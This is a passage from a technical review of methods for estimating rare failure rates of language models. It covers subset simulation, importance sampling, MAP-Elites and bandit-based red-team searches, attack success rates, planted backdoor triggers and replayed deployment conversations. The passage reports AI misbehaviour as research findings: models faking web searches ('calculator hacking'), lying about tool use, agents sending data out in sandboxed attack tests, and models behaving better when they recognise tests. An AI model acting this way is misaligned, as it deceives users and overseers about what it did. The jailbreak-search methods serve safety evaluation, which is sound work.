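For Sonnet at high effort, the length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three each contribute a factor of 0.1, and 335 of the last 1,000 answers passed the fourth, so the estimated rate of answers that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.000335. The relative error would be about 17% if the samples within each level were independent, and about 30% if each later level carried only as much information as 250 independent samples. Direct sampling with the same 3,700 runs would be expected to produce only one or two answers that long, for a relative error of about 90%.

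The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 has more than one cause. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts to Sonnet. If the blocked prompts were counted as short answers, Sonnet's rate on the remaining prompts was about 12 in 10,000, which reduces the gap from 39-fold to about 11-fold. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, it had nearly always used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

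Answer length was a useful severity score, even though it rises abruptly near a failure. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold went straight from 645 tokens to 20,000. Prompts that produced 645-token answers were evidently closer to those that made the model run on without stopping, even though answers of that length hardly look like near misses.

Answer length also produces ties between answers. Subset simulation assumes that a tenth of the sample lies above each threshold, which isn't true if many answers have the same length. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts for Qwen3-14B from 100 random numbers instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and they gave no estimate. They acknowledge that ties can bias the results and that RareTrap doesn't yet correct for them.

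### How much the rate depends on the prompts

Changing the surrogate changes which prompts RareTrap sends and can greatly change the measured rate. The table gives the estimated chance that each of eight open models produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, first with prompts built from the model's own tokens and then with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's tokens.

| Model | Own tokens | Qwen3-0.6B's tokens |
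|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues describe the changes as up to two orders of magnitude (a hundredfold), but the largest here is 59-fold, for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Neither source of tokens gives consistently higher rates.

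Smaller choices about how prompts are generated also affect the results. In a separate test, Eshra and colleagues kept Nemotron-Nano-9B's own tokens but changed how the random numbers select them. More than half of 100 prompts made the model reach the length limit with the usual method, while 95% of the answers were at most 843 tokens long with a simpler method that ignores how the tokens are spread out in the embedding space. For Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-0.6B's tokens, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut the estimated rate from 1% to 0.086%.

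They therefore say that the figures are not estimates of how often these failures happen in use. They consider the comparison between models fair because a fixed surrogate gives every model the same prompts. This is true for the chosen prompts, but the size of the difference between models may not carry over to others. The newer model Qwen3.8-27B was 55 times as likely as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to exceed 20,000 tokens when the prompts came from Qwen3-0.6B's tokens, but 13 times as likely when they came from Qwen2.5-0.5B's.

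The maths problems show the same dependence in a simpler form. Since 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the juggling problem came from the fraction 2/7, its failure rate would have fallen by roughly four fifths if the template had not allowed that value, even with the same model. A tester can correct for this kind of choice afterwards, because the probability of each value is known. If 2/7 is ten times rarer in real questions than in the template, the tester can give those failures a tenth of the weight.

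This correction doesn't work for prompts from real users, because nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. Direct sampling needs only a random sample of real prompts. But importance weights require the probability, and the random walk and subset simulation need at least a way to compare how likely two inputs are. This is why Wu and Hilton chose every token independently and why RareTrap starts from normally distributed random numbers. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, which would also supply their probabilities. The estimate would then be only as realistic as the prompts the second model generates.

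Wu and Hilton also describe a use for a deliberately unrealistic input distribution. A model might behave well in tests but badly once it recognises that it is in real use. To check for this, a tester could choose a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might meet, and then estimate whether the chance of a catastrophic output is above zero. Detecting such a small chance matters more here than measuring it exactly, and the estimates of zero from the input searches suggest that the method may miss it.

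### Rare answers to a single prompt

When the only source of chance is the model's choice of tokens, the probability of any given answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn. Angell and colleagues use this to estimate q(x), the chance that a single run on prompt x gives a harmful answer.

The experiments sample answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and use a program to judge them. They then correct the count of harmful answers with importance weights. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.

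Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the less safe version gives one in half of its runs. Harmful answers from the less safe version then have an average weight of 0.0002. If all their weights were equal, 1,000 answers from that version would estimate the original model's rate with a relative error of about 3%, whereas 1,000 answers sampled directly from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

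Real weights are far from equal, because small differences multiply over a long answer. If two harmful answers are each 200 tokens long, and the less safe version favours one answer's tokens by an average of 5% more than the other's, their weights differ by a factor of about 17,000. A few answers can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the less safe version as close to the original as they can while it still produces enough harmful answers.

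They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five open models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted answers with a count from 10,000 directly sampled ones. Most estimates agreed closely with the counts, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. The reduction was similar for two less dangerous faults, flattering the user and making up facts.

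The comparison with direct sampling is weaker for the rarest answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, the relative error of the direct estimate is still 32%. Angell and colleagues say that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, but for a single request at that rate, the direct count is too noisy to confirm their claim.

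As with any narrow proposal, the estimate will usually leave out a kind of harmful answer that the less safe version almost never gives.

The judge's mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the example above, the original model gives a good answer nearly every time and the less safe version does so half the time, so a typical good answer has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a sample of 1,000, that mistake adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. A person should reread the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

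*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is a later paper on the same problem, with much rarer events and better reference rates. It criticises earlier experiments for relying on a handful of brute-force hits or on language models as judges. Its tests cover more than 300 events with independently estimated rates, some as low as one in a billion, on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For outputs that contain particular tokens and occur at rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computing time needed to train the proposal.

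Even so, individual estimates can be far off. With 128 answers per estimate on the smaller model, the error for events rarer than one in 10 million stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events. That would be accurate enough to tell a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million.

An accurate rate for one prompt may be a poor estimate of the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also used the rates they measured to forecast the risk on unseen requests.

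Measuring q(x) more precisely also doesn't make up for testing too few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer in a tenth of runs and all the others are safe, so the prevalence is 1 in 100,000. A tester who measured q(x) perfectly for 313 random prompts would have a 3% chance of including a dangerous one, and would otherwise estimate the prevalence at zero.

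## Red-teaming experiments that map failures without a known rate

The experiments in the previous section could check an estimated failure rate because they used an input distribution fixed in advance. Red teaming usually has no such distribution, because people or programs write prompts intended to cause failures. The results can still show where failures occur and whether they cluster.

### Whether failing prompts are neighbours

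Some of the most direct evidence of clustering comes from Broadwater and Broadwater. Of the prompts that drew no unsafe answer from Qwen 2.5 7B in their five-run experiment, 16% drew at least one in their 150-run experiment. They tried to predict which ones would by looking at each prompt's 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Among the tenth of prompts with the most failing neighbours, about 37% later failed, 2.31 times the average. For Gemma 3n E4B, which fails less often, the figures were about 7% and 1.82 times. The neighbours came from other groups of requests, so the pattern isn't just rewordings of one request failing together.

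They also ranked the prompts in other ways. The table shows how many times more hidden failures the top tenth of each ranking contained than a random tenth. The wording features are 35 simple measures such as length, punctuation and reading difficulty.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Share of failures among 20 nearest neighbours | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Program trained on wording features | 2.48 | 1.12 |
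| Program trained on embeddings | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Program trained on both | 2.54 | 1.87 |

The prompt features that best predict failures depend on the model. Wording features predicted Qwen's failures as well as embeddings did. They were nearly useless for Gemma, where taking the longest prompts first did almost as well as using embeddings. Gemma had only 214 hidden failures, so its figures are rough, and the 95% interval for the 1.87 figure is 1.34 to 2.36.

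This clustering is loose, since even the best ranking left three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures outside its top tenth. Some of the clustering may also come from the judge's errors. When one of the researchers reread 200 answers, about a fifth of those the judge had flagged weren't failures. If the judge tends to wrongly flag answers on particular subjects, neighbouring prompts will seem to fail together even when the model answers them all well.

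Existing labels can also identify weak areas. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found labelled groups of questions with high error rates for various combinations of model and test set. But these errors are common, and none of this evidence concerns failures as rare as 1 in 100,000.

### Choosing coordinates for prompts

A tester can group prompts by which models fail on them rather than by their wording. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) recorded how 18 models did on 1,253 test questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. Clustering the questions by text embeddings alone left 45% of them outside any cluster. When the pattern of passes and failures made up most of the measured distance between questions, only 3% were left out, and most clusters mixed questions from different tests, such as science and maths.

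The number and tightness of the clusters depended heavily on how Saban filled in missing results. More than half of the pass/fail results were missing, because 12 of the models had no scores on three of the six tests. Filling each gap with that model's average gave 25 clusters and a silhouette score of 0.12. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when questions lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gave 10 clusters and a score of 0.77. The zeros themselves could explain the higher score, because having them in the same places would make questions look alike whatever the models did.

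In 1,000 shuffles of each model's results among the questions, with the cluster labels kept fixed, the score was never as high as the real one. So the models tend to fail on the same questions. However, this distance can't guide a search among new prompts, because a prompt has no position until many models have answered it.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) has a related limitation. It groups failures using embeddings of the prompt together with the model's wrong answer and the checker's verdict. This is sensible for describing failures to an engineer, but it can't show that failing prompts lie close together, because the distances also depend on the wrong answers and verdicts. An unbiased test of clustering needs coordinates that the tester can calculate before running the model.

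### Quality-diversity search

Automated red teaming often finds one trick that works and then produces many variations of it. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best result of each kind instead of only the best overall. Its most common form, MAP-Elites, comes from a 2015 paper by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune.

1. Choose a few traits of prompts, such as subject and style, and divide their possible values into a grid of cells.
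2. Run some starting prompts, give each answer a severity score, and store the prompt with the most harmful answer in each cell.
3. Pick a stored prompt, change it a little, and work out which cell the new prompt belongs to.
4. Run the new prompt. Store it if its cell is empty or if its answer is more harmful than that of the prompt already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

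Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues brought this search to language models in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, a typical grid has the category of risk on one axis and the style of attack on the other. The program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A judge then compares the answer to the new prompt with the answer already stored there. The method assumes a kind of clustering, in which a prompt that works for one sort of crime will often work for another after small changes.

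Later versions mostly change how the cells are defined. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) defines them by attack strategy and text encoding, so that a developer can see which kinds of attack work. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) forms groups from similarities in the text as the search runs, instead of using a preset grid.

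The usual measures of success are coverage (the share of cells that contain a prompt) and the sum of the stored severity scores. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses both. Neither depends on how many prompts in a cell passed, so neither measures a failure rate.

### Manifold of Failure

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used MAP-Elites to argue that failures form connected regions. One axis of their 25 × 25 grid measured how indirectly a prompt made its request, and the other how much authority the writer claimed. They started with 100 prompts and ran 15,000 rounds on each of three models. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores became the prompt's severity.

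| Model | Cells filled | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 |

Other search methods ran on the same budget. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the tested model's answers, filled 63% of the cells on GPT-OSS-20B, but only 73 of them scored above 0.5. MAP-Elites filled 36% of the cells and found twice as many above 0.5. Random prompts filled five cells, three of them harmful. MAP-Elites therefore seems good at finding varied failures, but part of its lead comes from the method of comparison, which counts cells, because MAP-Elites keeps the most harmful prompt in each cell.

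The comparison also has weak points. For Llama-3-8B, the results list the GCG method as filling 45 cells (7.2% of the grid) but having 173 cells above the threshold, which is impossible. Repeated runs can differ widely. Munshi and colleagues tested five more models three times each with 3,000 queries. Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 harmful cells with a standard deviation of 77, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95 with a standard deviation of 1.7. If GPT-OSS-20B varies as much as Mistral Large 3, a gap between 146 and 73 could be due to chance.

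### Whether the map shows clusters

Each cell on the maps shows the worst answer found there, and enough tries will produce a bad answer almost anywhere. On the map for Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled cells are harmful, and they form one huge connected area, which Munshi and colleagues take as direct evidence that failures form extended regions instead of isolated points. But the search averaged about 38 queries per filled cell. If every prompt had the same 7% chance of a harmful answer, with no clustering, 38 tries would produce at least one harmful answer in 94% of cells. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 66 queries per filled cell, a uniform chance of about 1.5% would produce the observed 64% share of harmful cells.

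Empty cells are also ambiguous. The settings include a quality threshold of 0.05 for empty cells, which apparently means that a prompt scoring lower can't fill one. If so, a cell stays empty either because the search never reached it or because every prompt tried there got a safe answer. The random search results support this reading. Random search filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B but only five on GPT-OSS-20B, although a prompt's position on the grid doesn't depend on the model under test.

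The harmful share of filled cells can make a defence look much less effective than it is. Munshi and colleagues added a program that rewrites each prompt before it reaches Llama-3-8B, and they report that this share fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, so the number of harmful cells fell from 370 to about 107.

Another problem is that GPT-5-Mini, one of the three tested models, scored every prompt on both axes, and language models asked for a score between 0 and 1 often give round numbers. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so a scorer that used only multiples of 0.05 would never place a prompt in the rows that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. With the same gaps on both axes, it could reach 441 of the 625 cells, or 71%, which is close to the highest coverage in the study. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of lower harm on Llama-3-8B at authority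 levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and they interpret such bands as thresholds at which models recognise authority. Rounding could produce similar bands, but it should also produce them on the other axis, where they describe none, so this is only a possible explanation.

How harm was scored may explain why no method got GPT-5-Mini above exactly 0.50. The settings suggest that the judges' votes and their average probability each make up half of the score, so an answer that both judges called safe could not exceed 0.5. An average score of 0.47 would then mean that the judges gave a probability of about 0.94 while voting "safe", so they may have been reporting confidence in their verdict instead of how harmful the answer was. In that case, GPT-5-Mini's scores do not indicate near misses, and a search for higher scores would be following noise.

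Every prompt on the map descends from one of the 100 starting prompts. Half of the changes only shift a prompt along one of the axes, so a successful prompt tends to fill nearby cells with variants of itself. Ten harmful cells in a row may come from one request in ten slightly different forms. Like tests written from a single template, these provide much less information than ten independent prompts.

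### Random sampling within cells

To check for clustering, a tester could have a program without access to the results write many prompts, use the scorer to sort them into cells, and run a random sample from each cell. This would give each cell a failure rate instead of a maximum. If failures cluster on these axes, neighbouring cells will have more similar rates than distant ones. Otherwise, the rates will differ only by chance.

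Tightly bounding each cell's failure rate would require a much coarser grid. Spreading 15,000 queries over 625 cells gives 24 per cell, and 24 passes only show that a cell's failure rate is below about 12%. A 5 × 5 grid would have 600 queries per cell, and 600 passes would lower that bound to 0.5%.

Such a sample could also help estimate prevalence, as it could with any other division into categories. The tester would sort a sample of real prompts into the same cells, without running the model on them, to find each cell's share of the input distribution. The model would also have to fail as often on the prompts tested in a cell as on real prompts in that cell, and the safest way to ensure this is to draw the test prompts from real use too. The map from MAP-Elites would still help the tester decide which cells to test more.

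### Moving effort to what works

A bandit algorithm is a simple way to divide tests between styles of attack based on the failures already found. Koopman's rule instead divides a search according to beliefs held before anything fails.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, trained a separate prompt writer for each of ten styles, such as role play, slang and historical settings, and compared two rules for choosing between them. The epsilon-greedy rule picks the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the style with the highest value of

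success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of attempts and n the number in that style. The second term is large for styles with few attempts, so the rule keeps returning to them until it has good evidence that they are worse.

They measured how much the choice of style mattered against Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the first attempt.

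| Prompt writer | Random style | Bandit (epsilon-greedy) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained for each style | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit noticeably helped an untrained writer but added only 2.9 percentage points for trained ones. That is a difference of three requests out of the 104 in the test set, which could easily be due to chance.

Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose each model's weaknesses, but the two rules agreed on the most-used style for only one of four models. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy chose slang most often (46% of attempts), while the upper-confidence-bound rule chose historical settings most often (24%) and slang in only 7%.

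This disagreement isn't surprising, because epsilon-greedy gives each unfavoured style only about 1% of the attempts, or around ten out of 1,040. If a style happens to fail to break the model in its first few attempts, it may never get enough further attempts for a tester to estimate its true success rate. To compare styles, a tester would do better to give each one a fixed number of random attempts before starting the bandit.

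Bandit algorithms also need failures to learn from. If each style works once in 100,000 attempts, the observed success rates will all still be zero after 1,000 attempts. The upper-confidence-bound rule will have divided the attempts equally, and epsilon-greedy will have had no data favoring any style.

### Rewarding variety

A bandit algorithm receives the same reward for the hundredth version of a known failure as for the first example of a new one. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt-writing model, rewarding it more when its prompts covered topics unlike those of its earlier prompts. They represented topics with embeddings from a safety classifier. A prompt's topic diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to its k nearest neighbours among the successful prompts.

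They compared RedTopic with CALM, an earlier method that rewards unusual words, in 10,240 attempts against GPT-4o.

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Average topic diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.9% |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.139 | 3.2% |

CALM produced three and a half times as many failures as RedTopic, but its examples are mostly variations on stories about assassins. RedTopic's failures were spread more evenly over standard categories of harm. Adding the topic reward to CALM lowered its success rate to 52% and raised its topic diversity to 0.036, so some of the trade-off comes from the reward and not from other differences between the methods. RedTopic's smaller, more varied set is probably more useful for finding problems to fix.

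The combined score, roughly success rate times diversity, is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues say that RedTopic finds 50% more distinct topic-level vulnerabilities than earlier methods, but the score doesn't count topics. If a search found more than k nearly identical prompts on each of 100 topics, every prompt's nearest neighbours would be on its own topic, and the diversity would be close to zero, just as if the search had found only one topic. More successes also tend to bring neighbours closer together, which lowers the score of a productive method. Sorting the failures into kinds, as for the Good–Turing estimate, would measure distinct failures more directly.

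### Equal or proportional effort

A tester who already has clusters can give each one the same number of tests or a number proportional to its size. Saban compared the two methods by how well a small test ranked the clusters from a model's weakest to its strongest. The measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Number of tests | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|
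| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The results for small budgets look wrong. Saban attributes them to the proportional rule first giving every cluster at least three tests, but that would take 75 tests for 25 clusters. Ten tests can reach at most ten clusters, so they can't produce a near-perfect ranking of all 25. The score may have covered only the clusters that received enough tests.

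With 100 or more tests, equal effort did slightly better. This makes sense for ranking, because estimating a failure rate to a given precision takes as many tests in a small cluster as in a large one. Neyman allocation, which normally gives larger clusters more tests, would suit estimating the failure rate over the whole set.

The comparison used clusters that Saban built partly from the tested models' results. When the clusters were built only from other models' results, a proportional rule with a minimum per cluster scored 0.81 with 50 tests, while random selection scored 0.34. With 500 tests, the rule scored 0.82 and random selection 0.80. Knowing the clusters therefore helps most when tests are scarce, at least for models that, like these, fail on most of the questions.

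### What attack success rate measures

Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal is a harmful request from a fixed list, and many studies count it as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds.

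One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. It scored its own method on the best of 392 answers to each request, but GCG on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates measure different things, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

Simple repetition is effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the model's randomness set high, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. The results from Ziakas and colleagues show a similar effect. Their upper-confidence-bound version succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama 2 7B with one attempt and 99%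 with ten, close to the 98% expected from ten independent attempts at 34% each.

The list of goals matters as much as the number of attempts. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline.

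Equally safe models can also look different if the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. In one example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured attack success rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second.

Saban found much larger errors in tests of AI agents, where a sandbox recorded what the agents did. The attacks tried to make an agent send data over the network. In one family of attacks, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but the agents had only described or simulated the action and never issued a network command. In another family, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did issue the command in 9 of 30 runs, and the judge reported no successes. For failures that consist of an action,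 a log of what the agent did is far more reliable than a language model's reading of the conversation.

An attack success rate is useful as a measure of how hard a model is to break for an attacker with a stated method and number of attempts. Even with a perfect judge and one attempt per goal, it doesn't measure the prevalence of failures in real use, because every goal on the list counts equally, however seldom users ask for it, and the attacker writes prompts that are likely to work. This is preferential sampling, and importance weights can't correct it when the probabilities of real prompts are unknown.

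### Searching for planted triggers

None of these searches can show what share of the existing failures it missed. Researchers can measure this by training a model to misbehave whenever the prompt contains one of several secret phrases, or triggers, and then running the search on that model. The search's recall is the share of triggers it finds.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers planted triggers in language models, and entrants had to recover them knowing only which outputs they produced. The leading entries found text that reliably produced those outputs, but they recovered only about a sixth of the planted triggers. Many other strings had the same effect. A search can therefore succeed at making a model fail and still miss most of the failures deliberately planted in it.

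*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers in the changes that training made to the model's weights, instead of trying prompts. In its worked example, the trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases. Even a billion random guesses would almost certainly miss the right one. The method ranked one of the four tokens first in the vocabulary, without knowing the phrase, its length or whether a trigger existed. An auditor could then try likely completions.

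Its scoring counts a trigger as recovered only if the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. The models also learned decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest behaviour, so a method can't pass just by detecting that a phrase was treated differently in training. Decoys would also be hard for prompt searches, because a prompt containing part of the trigger may look safe, leaving no partial successes to guide the search.

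Developers could plant triggers in a model to estimate how likely red teaming is to detect a failure, which is otherwise unknown. Suppose a developer plants 20 triggers in copies of a model and a search finds 15 of them. The search's recall is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the real model contained a similar trigger, a search that found nothing would lower that to 20%. This calculation is valid only if the real trigger is about as easy to find as the planted ones. The developer should vary the planted triggers in length, rarity and how much nearby prompts reveal about them, and report recall separately for each kind.

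## Evidence from deployment: replayed conversations, screened traffic and forecasts

A company that already runs a chatbot can sample from the input distribution D by drawing conversations at random from its logs, whereas red teamers pick prompts they expect to cause failures. The company can replay the sample with a new model, search the logs for failures that have already happened, or extrapolate to forecast failures across more queries than it can test.

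### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a model will fail before the public uses it. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run a program that looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
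4. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt for each category, count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare.

This is direct sampling, with past conversations standing in for future ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 had no forecast of its own, so there were three sets of forecasts, each covering 20 categories of failure. The data leave out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't share their data, so even the rates after release describe only part of real use.

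OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Forecast error | Error assuming no change |
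|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

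Over all 20 categories, the median error for GPT-5.4 is again about 1.5, and assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat that assumption, but their test did not support this (p = 0.66).

They point out that the simulation did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change. Still, the simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate.

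The simulation has a clearer advantage over hand-picked difficult prompts. For categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so they predicted no change.

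Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them after the release, on 20 April, with forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes can't have influenced the revision. The team then found and corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. For the comparison with difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value shouldn't count as confirmation.

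### An unexpected failure, and a forecast 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it as a category beforehand. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit program on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so the method would have given a warning.

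This is one success with a fairly common failure, the most frequent kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it is little evidence of whether the audit would detect something that occurs once in 50,000 replies. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so there was no second failure to test the audit on.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall to a sixth of its previous level, but the rate tripled. Chance can't explain the error, because if the simulation replayed about 200,000 conversations, the true rate would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

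To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect one, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. The fix still has to be tested on a later release.

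The forecasts and outcomes also rely on the same judge, so a close match shows that the simulation reproduces the judge's verdicts, whether or not they are right. GPT-5.4's reported rate for self-harm was 3.7 in 100,000. If the judge wrongly flags 3 good replies in 100,000, it will do so both before and after release. Most of the reported rate would then be false alarms, and comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't reveal them.

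Models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better as a result, a problem that replayed conversations avoid. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they run commands, edit files and send requests. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. A second language model therefore simulated the response to each command in 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. This simulator could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated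 run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. This is encouraging, but runs that look alike in general can still differ in the unusual situations that cause rare failures.

### When the users change

A replay estimates the failure rate for the people who used the old model. Suppose requests to move money make up 0.1% of old conversations and the new model mishandles 1% of them. These failures add 1 in 100,000 to the forecast rate. If the release includes a payments feature that raises the requests' share to 1%, the failures will add 10 in 100,000. A developer who expects the change can give those conversations ten times the weight. If the old logs contain no such requests, the developer has nothing to reweight, and the forecast leaves out the new failures.

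The simulation replaces only one reply, so it doesn't capture how users react and the conversation develops after the new model answers differently. Early experiments with several simulated turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. People who want to misuse the model can also adopt new methods after release, which old conversations don't contain.

Williams and colleagues tested a large change in users by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. That increase is fairly small for conversations about two years old, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts from public data. But both datasets consist of ordinary chats, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work if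 a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

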